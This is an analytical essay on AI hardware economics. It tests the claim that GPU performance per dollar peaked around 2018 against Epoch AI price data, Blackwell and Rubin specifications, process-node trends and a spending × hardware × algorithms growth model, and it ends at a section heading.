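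The 41% is a weak test of Dettmers's date, though, because the fitted curve assumes a single growth rate for the whole period and so can't detect a slowdown in 2018. The period also includes 2016 and 2017, when NVIDIA added FP16 hardware and then Tensor Cores, and that large jump raises the fitted rate for every year. The 27% a year since the V100 is probably closer to the recent pace.

The price data are weak too. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for these GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find reliable prices for them.

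Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including gaming cards, and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the best-value GPU of each month, it doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26% a year. Growth of 27% a year since the V100 therefore looks like a continuation of the trend from before the supposed peak, at least for arithmetic that runs on Tensor Cores.

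### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Launch prices also don't reflect what happens later in a chip's life. Epoch AI has estimated the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips for each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The estimate covers 24 chips from six companies, weights each chip by its share of spending, and adjusts for inflation.

To compare chips with different number formats, Epoch multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 gets the same score in FP16 (989 × 16) as in FP8 (1,979 × 8), so halving the bits doesn't count as progress by itself. US export rules use the same measure, called Total Processing Performance.

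By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Growth was very uneven. It was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. These are Epoch's values for the main NVIDIA chips, relative to an H100 at its late-2025 price:

| Chip and time of purchase | Bit-normalized performance per dollar |
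|---|---|
| A100, early 2023 | 0.63 |
| H100, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| H100, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| GB200, late 2025 | 1.76 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 2.33 |

In early 2023, the H100 had about three times the performance of the A100 but only 27% more performance per dollar. A reader of that table at the start of 2024 could reasonably have concluded that performance per dollar had almost stopped improving. Patel and Nishball argue that the A100 was cheaper for inference, counting purchase, power and hosting, because memory bandwidth had risen much less than price from the A100 to the H100.

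They attribute most of that price increase to NVIDIA's profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or 16 to 21% of the $30,000 to $40,000 that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in 2024, which suggests that margins stayed high. The H100 became 25% better value between 2023 and 2025 without any change to its peak speed, because its price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real price further.

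This matters for Dettmers's argument because he derives the peak from physics, while a flat price-performance curve during a shortage mostly reflects what sellers could charge. A rising curve may likewise reflect only a price cut. Patel and Nishball expected stronger competition to keep Blackwell's prices from rising as much as the H100's had.

Performance per dollar depends heavily on which price is used. Epoch gives Google's TPU v6e a score of 5.9, two and a half times the GB300's, but bases it on what Google pays its manufacturing partner. Epoch warns that this makes the TPU look better relative to NVIDIA's chips, whose prices include NVIDIA's margin.

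Rental prices provide a rough check on the Blackwell jump. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* gives about $3.82 an hour for a B200 in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis listed an index price of $2.82 for the H100 a month earlier. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in FP16 and rents for 1.35 times as much, so it does 1.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar, close to Epoch's 1.76 for the GB200.

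The 49% is still a poor guide to the long run. The series begins when the H100 was new and scarce and ends just after a new generation replaced it, and both raise the average. The series also uses peak speeds, which can miss the benefit of linking more chips together. For instance, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.04 on B300 servers and $0.01 on GB300 racks at the same output speed.

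### Starting from the V100

Epoch also compares the GB300 with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the bit-normalized performance at 5.5 times the price in 2025 dollars, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. But much of that gain came with the first Tensor Cores in 2017, so it predates the period since 2018.

The V100 gives a fairer baseline. Its launch price of $10,000 is about $13,200 in 2025 dollars, since US consumer prices have risen by about a third. Epoch estimates the GB300's price at $38,000 to $49,000, and the table uses $43,000.

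| | V100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-normalized performance | 125 × 16 = 2,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 30 |
| Price in 2025 dollars | $13,200 | $43,000 | 3.3 |
| Performance per dollar | 0.15 | 1.4 | 9 |

The 37-fold gain shrinks to about ninefold, or 32% a year over eight years. Some of this remaining gain still comes from FP4. The GB300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, rather than the usual two times, and Epoch's measure counts the extra FP4 circuits as a 50% improvement for every user.

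Those circuits do not help a buyer who works in FP8 or FP16. For that buyer, the gain since the V100 is about sixfold, or 25% a year. The GB300's score relative to the H100 falls from 2.33 to 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76, so the GB300 is worse value than the GB200 unless the buyer needs the extra memory.

### What has barely improved

Dettmers's claim holds up better for FP32 arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary cores, which none of his six features speeds up. The V100 does 15.7 TFLOP/s of it, or 1.6 GFLOP/s per dollar at its launch price. The H100 does 2.4 GFLOP/s per dollar. NVIDIA lists 160 TFLOP/s for the GB200's pair of GPUs, or 80 each, which is 2.1 GFLOP/s per dollar, less than the H100. Performance per dollar rose 36% over seven years, or about 80% after adjusting for inflation, while the older trend would have produced a sevenfold gain.

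Without Tensor Cores and lower-precision number formats, GPUs have improved very little per dollar since 2018. This version of the claim holds up, but it is weaker than the original because AI developers do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, and because the slow growth of FP32 performance is partly a design choice. NVIDIA could have built more ordinary cores if customers had wanted them.

Stagnation in memory bandwidth per dollar is harder to dismiss, since decode depends on bandwidth and NVIDIA has every reason to improve it. A dollar bought 146 MB/s of bandwidth with a P100 in 2016 and only 122 MB/s with an H100 six years later. The GB200 raised this to 213 MB/s, a gain of 46% in eight years, or about 5% a year. The gain is 2.4-fold when measured from the V100, which offered little bandwidth for its price. Performance per dollar on bandwidth-limited work therefore stagnated for years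 and recovered only with Blackwell.

Del Sozzo and colleagues share some of Dettmers's pessimism. They doubt that GPUs can keep improving at past rates, because number formats with fewer bits and packages with several dies may soon yield diminishing returns.

Whether Rubin improves on the GB200's performance per dollar will depend on its price. Rubin has 1.6 times the GB200's dense FP16 speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth. Given the GB200's estimated price of $37,500, Rubin will offer more FP16 speed per dollar only if it costs less than about $60,000, and more bandwidth per dollar only below about $90,000.

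## Hardware gains beyond the six features

Designers can still make machines faster without new number formats or matrix circuits. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) lists three ways: improving individual chips, putting more dies in each package, and linking more packages together. Companies can also build separate chips for different parts of the work.

### Smaller transistors

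Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node. Names like "3 nm" no longer match the size of anything on the chip, but each node still fits more transistors into the same area, and each transistor takes less energy to switch. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs, made the H100 and Blackwell with versions of its 5 nm technology and makes Rubin at 3 nm. It advertises these gains:

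| Node | Production | Compared with | Power at the same speed | Speed at the same power | Density of a typical chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 5 nm | 34% lower | 18% higher | 1.3 times |
| 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | N3E | 25–30% lower | 10–15% higher | 1.15 times |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | N2 | 25–30% lower | 10–15% higher | 1.2 times |

Together, these steps multiply density by 1.8 and energy efficiency by about three in the eight years after 5 nm arrived in 2020. Efficiency improves by roughly 14% a year. At the old pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, density would have risen 16-fold. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, also notes that the time between nodes is increasing.

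SRAM, the fast on-chip memory, has shrunk even less. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell covered 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. The cell in N3E, a 3 nm process, is no smaller, and the 2 nm cell covers about 0.0175. A model with 70 billion weights in 8 bits needs 560 billion cells, which would cover 11,800 square millimetres at 3 nm, the area of 14 H100s, not counting wiring. At 2 nm, the cells would still cover the area of 12 H100s. Designers of chips that keep the whole model in SRAM therefore can't expect smaller transistors to solve their capacity problem.

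The cost per transistor has probably stopped falling too. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press estimates put a 5 nm wafer at around $16,000, a 3 nm one at $20,000 and a 2 nm one at $30,000. At those prices and the densities above, a transistor costs about 4% less at 3 nm than at 5 nm, but 30% more at 2 nm than at 3 nm.

Expensive transistors add little to the price of AI chips. A wafer holds about 60 dies as large as the H100's, so at $20,000 per wafer, two dies cost about $670, or $1,300 if half the dies on the wafer are defective. That is a few percent of a GPU's price. The expense is a much bigger problem for makers of cheap chips than for NVIDIA.

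### Larger packages

A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one step. The H100's die nearly fills that area at 814 square millimetres. The newest machines print finer details but expose only half the area, so dies may have to shrink.

NVIDIA got around the limit in Blackwell by joining two full-size dies so that software treats them as one GPU. Rubin also has two. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA moved Rubin's circuits for communicating with other chips onto separate small dies, or chiplets, which leaves more of each main die for arithmetic. In 2025, NVIDIA announced a plan to put four main dies in each package of Rubin Ultra, the next version.

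Adding dies to a GPU makes it faster but doesn't necessarily make arithmetic cheaper. Two dies take twice the silicon and about twice the power of one, and the package costs more. The buyer saves a little because fewer GPUs need fewer boards, cables and processors, and because data travel a shorter distance within a package than between two.

Packaging lowers costs more directly when the dies are small. If a process leaves 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the share of working dies is e^(−area × defects), which is 44% for an 814 mm² die and 67% for one half that size. Building the same chip from two half-size dies would then yield 50% more usable silicon per wafer. AMD's MI300X uses eight small compute dies. Dettmers concedes that chiplets can still lower costs. NVIDIA has mostly not taken this gain because its dies are near the maximum size, although it rescues many faulty dies by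 switching off the damaged multiprocessors.

### Linking 72 GPUs

Until 2024, NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest connection between GPUs, usually joined eight GPUs in one server. The GB200 NVL72 uses it to join 72 in a rack. Each GPU has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, half in each direction, and can reach any other through the switches at the same speed.

This helps mixture-of-experts models most. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 GB of weights in FP8. If each GPU in an eight-GPU server serves 64 users with 8,192 tokens of text each, each expert receives 16 tokens per step on average. Nearly every expert is then in use, so the GPUs must read all the weights, or 84 GB per GPU. In a rack of 72 GPUs with the same number of users per GPU, each GPU holds only 9 GB of weights, and each expert receives an average of 144 tokens every time the GPU reads it.

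This also increases traffic between racks or servers, which slows decoding unless the links are fast. For each token in each expert layer, the GPUs send 7,168 numbers to eight experts and return the results, about 172 KB in total. Over 58 expert layers and 64 users, that comes to 0.64 GB per GPU. The table gives the minimum time for one decode step in milliseconds, assuming 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a cache of 70 KB per token (the size DeepSeek reports), and no overlap.

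| Setup | Reading weights | Reading caches | Exchanging data | Total | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs on NVLink | 10.5 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 63 |
| 72 GPUs on an 800 Gb/s network | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 82 |
| 72 GPUs on NVLink | 1.2 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 154 |

The rack produces 2.4 times as many tokens per GPU as the server. On an ordinary datacenter network, most of that gain disappears.

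Other comparisons show gains of a similar size. Epoch AI's index shows a factor of 1.9, and in the SemiAnalysis tests, cost per token differed fourfold between GB300 racks and B300 servers. Since both systems use Blackwell Ultra chips, this is probably the best public evidence for the value of the links.

NVIDIA's numbers are much larger and harder to use. It projects 30 times faster inference than on H100 servers for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, but that figure applies to a single response speed and includes gains from a newer chip and FP4. Its training projection is more informative because it compares about 32,800 GPUs of each kind. In that projection, the racks train four times as fast. The higher FP8 peak accounts for a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 1.6 for the links, the memory and everything else.

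Dettmers expects gains at this level to run out in 2026 or 2027. He is close to right for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the rack to 144 GPUs would cut the step in the example from 6.5 to 5.9 milliseconds, only a 10% speedup, because reading the weights already takes little of that time. A larger model would gain more because its weights take longer to read. Ten trillion weights at 4.5 bits take up 5.6 TB, which 72 Rubin GPUs would read in 4.1 milliseconds and 144 would read in about two.

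The timing has also slipped past his dates. Rubin kept the group at 72. The next rack, Kyber, links 144 packages of Rubin Ultra, and *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) mentions rumours of a delay from 2027 to 2028, which Nvidia didn't address. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects most of these racks to go into service only in 2029, because the first large racks also took long to deploy. He calls the system NVL576 because he counts each of the four dies planned per package as a GPU. Rack-level gains will probably continue after 2027, but there may be only one or two big steps left.

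Larger groups also run into power and cabling limits. The GPUs in a Rubin rack can draw 130 to 166 kilowatts, and many datacenters weren't ready for the previous generation's 100 kilowatts. Copper cables carry NVLink within the rack, and fast signals fade quickly in copper, so bigger groups will need optical links.

Some savings remain in the network and in datacenter power use. Rubin's switches can add up results as they pass through the network, as Ma and Patterson recommended, and NVIDIA estimates that this at most halves the traffic for such sums. NVIDIA also says that about 30% of a datacenter's power never reaches the GPUs, so eliminating that loss entirely would allow 1.43 times as much computing from the same supply. Chu and colleagues calculate that newer optical switches cut the power of the optical transceivers by about 70%, but the power of the whole cluster by only about 1%.

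### Chips for one part of the job

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, so a chip that does both always leaves some of its hardware underused. In 2025, NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX for prefill. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes it as a single die with 128 GB of graphics memory instead of HBM, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte. The CPX has 2 TB/s of bandwidth, a tenth of Rubin's. With roughly 20 PFLOP/s of dense FP4, it needs about 2,500 tokens per pass to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a long prompt supplies that many.

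Before the CPX arrived, ordinary memory became much more expensive, while long-term contracts held down the price of HBM. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that this removed much of ordinary memory's cost advantage and that NVIDIA was exploring prefill chips with HBM. The five types of rack that NVIDIA now lists for the Vera Rubin platform include racks of Groq chips but not the CPX. The Groq chips accelerate decode, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

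A prefill chip can reduce only the prefill part of the serving cost. If prefill accounts for half the cost and the chip halves that part, the total falls by a quarter. Coding agents would save less because they reuse most of their input from the cache.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are specialised in a different sense. They leave out what AI doesn't need, but they handle both phases and training as well. Patel and Singh date the release of Ironwood, Google's seventh TPU, to November 2025 and the first shipments of Trainium3, Amazon's first 3 nm AI chip, to December. The companies' specifications look surprisingly like NVIDIA's:

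| Chip | Dense FP8 (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte | Largest directly linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4.5 | 180 | 7.7 | 584 | 8 (72 as the GB200) |
| Ironwood | 4.6 | 192 | 7.4 | 626 | 9,216 |
| Trainium3 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 | 514 | 144 |

All three have nearly the same balance between arithmetic and memory, which suggests that dropping the GPU's general-purpose parts doesn't give a large gain in speed. Buying chips without NVIDIA's margin saves money, but a company can make that switch only once.

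Ironwood's clearest technical advantage is the number of chips it links into one group. Each chip connects directly only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, though, so messages between distant chips pass through other chips. Nesov argues that the group's size lets Google and Anthropic serve larger models in 2026 and 2027 than companies without many TPUs can.

AI laboratories have begun to design chips too. OpenAI announced one with the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2025 and planned to start deploying it in late 2026. Custom chips may also become less independent of NVIDIA. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, will be the first to work with NVIDIA on a custom version of high-bandwidth memory, alongside NVIDIA's technology for linking other companies' chips through NVLink. Patel and Singh cite estimates that GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI accelerator revenue, and conclude that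 no single design is best for every task.

### Rubin as a test case

Rubin introduces no shorter number format, so it shows what the other sources of progress can deliver. The last column shows Rubin's gain over the GB300 divided by 1.45, because Chu and colleagues estimated that Rubin's capital cost per GPU is 45% higher. The GB300 figures come from NVIDIA, except for power, which comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

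| | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin / GB200 | Rubin / GB300, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 (PFLOP/s) | 10 | 15 | 35 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Dense FP8 (PFLOP/s) | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Dense FP16 (PFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary FP32 (TFLOP/s) | 80 | – | 130 | 1.6 | – |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Memory (GB) | 186 | 288 | 288 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
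| NVLink (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.5–1.9 | – |

Chu and colleagues split the 3.5-fold gain in FP4 and FP8 into three factors:

1.4 (multiprocessors) × 2 (wider Tensor Cores) × 1.25 (clock rate) = 3.5

They count 160 multiprocessors on Blackwell and 224 on Rubin. A B200 has only 148 active multiprocessors, and using that number would attribute more of the gain to extra multiprocessors and less to clock speed.

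The wider Tensor Cores extend one of Dettmers's six features. The other two factors, which multiply to 1.75, depend mostly on the 3 nm process and the space that the chiplets freed. NVIDIA didn't widen the Tensor Cores for FP16, which became 1.6 times as fast. That is slightly less than those two factors predict, perhaps because 16-bit arithmetic uses more power and forces a lower clock. Ordinary FP32 arithmetic also became 1.6 times as fast. So a full process node and two years of design work made the chip about 60% faster without better matrix circuits.

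That is close to what Dettmers would predict once price and power are included. FP16 speed per dollar rises by about 10% over the GB300. FP16 speed per watt rises by 7% over the GB200 if Rubin runs at 1,800 watts, but falls by 17% at 2,300 watts. FP4 speed per watt rises 2.3-fold at the lower setting. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its performance by considerably less. Memory is the main exception to the pessimistic reading, because users get about 1.7 times the bandwidth per dollar from HBM4 whatever format they use. The per-dollar figures are provisional because they rely on a cost estimate from February 2026, before the final prices.

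NVIDIA projects that complete Rubin systems can train a model with 10 trillion weights using a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 systems. That is only 14% better than the peak figures alone would suggest. NVIDIA also projects that Rubin will cut the cost per token tenfold for one reasoning model. No single specification improved by more than 3.5 times, so the tenfold figure must depend on the chosen operating point. NVIDIA acknowledges that the advantage is greatest at fast response speeds, where older racks lose efficiency.

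NVIDIA confirmed on 17 November 2026 that Rubin was shipping, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the sales from Rubin's first quarter. Racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius (钛媒体, *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*). On 1 December, NVIDIA's Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

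The supply is still smaller than analysts had expected. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for the Rubin family to 1.63 million units because of production constraints. Shipping that many GPUs at 72,000 a month would take nearly two years, so Nomura may be counting chips at an earlier stage of production.

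### How far physics allows chips to go

Almost all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient such chips could become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Part of the calculation uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

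"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" (2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS processors, around 200 times that of processors at the time. No GPU had FP4 arithmetic in 2023, so the comparison required a conversion from other formats. Rubin supports FP4 and can be compared directly. At 1,800 watts, its peak is 1.9 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, so the estimated limit is about 240 times higher.

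Physical limits therefore don't explain a peak in 2018 or an end to progress in 2027. Peak FP16 speed per watt grew about 26% a year from the V100 to the GB200, and at that rate chips would take 24 years to reach the estimated limit. With only the 14% a year that TSMC's nodes provide, they would take about 42 years. However, nobody knows how to build chips near the limit, and the estimate doesn't include their cost.

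Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that better transistors no longer improve efficiency enough on their own, so number formats, model designs and software have to supply the rest. Under Lu's formula, a developer with a constant supply of power removes 25% of a model's avoidable loss over ten years of training if efficiency doubles every two years, 18% if it improves by 14% a year, and 14% if it doesn't improve at all.

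The CMOS estimate covers only the processor, and memory may become the tighter limit. At HBM4's 3 picojoules per bit, reading one 4.5-bit weight takes 13.5 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take about 0.1 picojoules on Rubin. Large batches spread the energy of reading weights across many users, but each user's cache must be read separately, so for long texts even perfectly efficient arithmetic would save very little energy.

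## Whether hardware is the binding constraint on AI progress

Dettmers's claim is about how much computing a dollar buys, not how much is for sale at the going price. Developers can run short of chips even while chips keep getting better, because scarcity depends on demand as well as engineering.

In 2026, NVIDIA shipped Rubin, a clear improvement on Blackwell. GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% by May of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which computing gets cheaper but usage grows faster than the price falls, so total spending rises. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still weren't buying enough to meet demand.

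Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold. The demand figure is much less reliable because it comes from counts of tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole, which mix large models with small, cheap ones. But even if demand grew half as fast, it would outgrow supply.

So computing is scarce. Whether better chips are the binding constraint depends on how much they add compared with larger budgets and better methods.

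### Multiplying three growth rates

A rough calculation shows how much each of these contributes:

yearly growth = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The result is growth in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles. With plausible recent values, the total is

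3 × 1.45 × 6 ≈ 26

If chips stopped improving tomorrow and nothing else changed, it would be 3 × 1 × 6 = 18.

Losing the chip factor would cut annual growth in effective compute by almost a third, from 26-fold to 18-fold, but would slow progress by only 11%. Dettmers himself accepts that steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources, so progress follows the logarithm of effective compute. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 29 months instead of 25.

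OpenAI's spending on computing tripled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. Anthropic's grew fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Neither company publishes full accounts, and Epoch calls its estimates of the labs' computing more tentative than its usual data. The OpenAI figure fits other evidence. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts its commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so spending on research and training may have grown at a different rate.

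The 1.45 lies between two estimates of yearly growth in performance per dollar, 41% for NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs since 2007 and 49% for all AI chips from 2023 to 2025, but it may be too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.52-fold a year, while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 26% a year, close to the 27% for GPUs since the V100.

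The factor of 6 is the largest and the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single capability scale, then compares capability with training compute to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better software. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

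Other estimates range from about 3 to 60 times a year. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, using data from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about 3, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still used that number. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16 to 60. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute at the time. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends on two or three models, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure progress at the frontier.

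Each row of the next table changes one or two values. The last column shows how much slower progress would be without better chips, measured on the logarithmic scale.

| Change from the central case | Spending | Performance per dollar | Algorithms | Total | Total without better chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.45 | 6 | 26 | 18 | 11% |
| Spending grows as at Anthropic | 4 | 1.45 | 6 | 35 | 24 | 10% |
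| Spending grows as at the big cloud companies | 1.7 | 1.45 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 14% |
| Chips improve as they have since the V100 | 3 | 1.27 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 8% |
| Chips improve at the top of Epoch's range | 3 | 1.66 | 6 | 30 | 18 | 15% |
| Older algorithmic estimate | 3 | 1.45 | 3 | 13 | 9 | 14% |
| Low end of the MIRI estimate | 3 | 1.45 | 16 | 70 | 48 | 9% |
| Spending stops growing | 1 | 1.45 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 | 17% |
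| Spending stops growing, older algorithmic estimate | 1 | 1.45 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 25% |

Better chips are the smallest of the three factors in every row where spending still grows. They matter most in the last two rows, which are the relevant cases for Dettmers because he expects the money to run out.

The hardware half of the calculation is consistent with actual training runs. If spending grows 3× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.45×, training compute should grow 3 × 1.45 = 4.35× a year. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×.

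### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

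The final training run of a typical Claude model, at 10²⁶ operations, uses only a small part of Anthropic's computing capacity. An H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so the run takes about 69 million GPU-hours. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, and a million could finish the run in about three days. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.82 an hour for an H100, the run would cost about $200 million, or half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year.

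The figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply, Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

Anthropic also has a reason to stress this point. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that several American laws define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that the company has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵. Its models fall below the current threshold, which supports its case. But a specific false statement about its own training runs would be risky, and the published data also support what it said.

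Those data compare pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, with scores on an Anthropic version of Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o1, and across the Sonnet versions, came after pretraining.

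xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch knows of, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improvements in method that other labs had made.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

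### Algorithms need computing too

This qualification is a problem for the growth calculation, which treats the three factors as independent. If researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, a stall in chip improvement would eventually reduce the 6 as well.

Researchers test most ideas by training models. The laboratories use a lot of their computing this way, and Transformer quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on why: a developer wants to be sure a method works before betting a large run on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula that Ryan Greenblatt had proposed:

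software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that counting those chips separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

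The same formula gives a rough estimate of how a hardware stall would affect algorithmic progress. After a year without the usual 45% improvement, research compute would be 1/1.45 of what it would have been. Since 1.45^0.45 is 1.18, algorithmic progress would be about 15% slower. After five years it would be 57% slower. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise have kept growing sixfold a year, it would grow only about 2.3-fold in the fifth year without better chips. Total growth that year would be sevenfold instead of 26-fold, even with spending still tripling. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be 40% slower, compared with 11% if the stall didn't affect algorithms.

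This is the most serious weakness of the simple calculation, although the exponents are only one person's modelling choice. A laboratory could also reduce the effect by moving chips from serving customers to research. However, AI labour also runs on chips, even though the formula counts it as labour.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include a similar link in their model. They assume that investment in computing spills over into algorithmic progress, so slower growth in computing also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out runaway improvement in software alone.

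The second complication is that some improvements make much difference only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. As a real example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites research by Gundlach and colleagues in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains a larger advantage over the older LSTM as scale increases. The post also suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct a mistaken rule for balancing model size against training data partly because the mistake did little harm in smaller runs.

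If many improvements work like this, part of the sixfold gain comes from building larger clusters and would fade if clusters stopped growing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide some evidence. They combined the public training recipe and the public dataset of each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with at most 10¹⁹ operations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

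That is far below six. Scale may explain some of the gap, but the study also leaves out everything after pretraining and everything the leading laboratories keep secret, and it measured capability with fairly easy tests. Davidson expects scale to have little effect in practice because he thinks companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, at about their current scale, which leaves little time for growth in scale to distort the result. He says he is guessing at how they measure it, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

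### What limits the supply of chips

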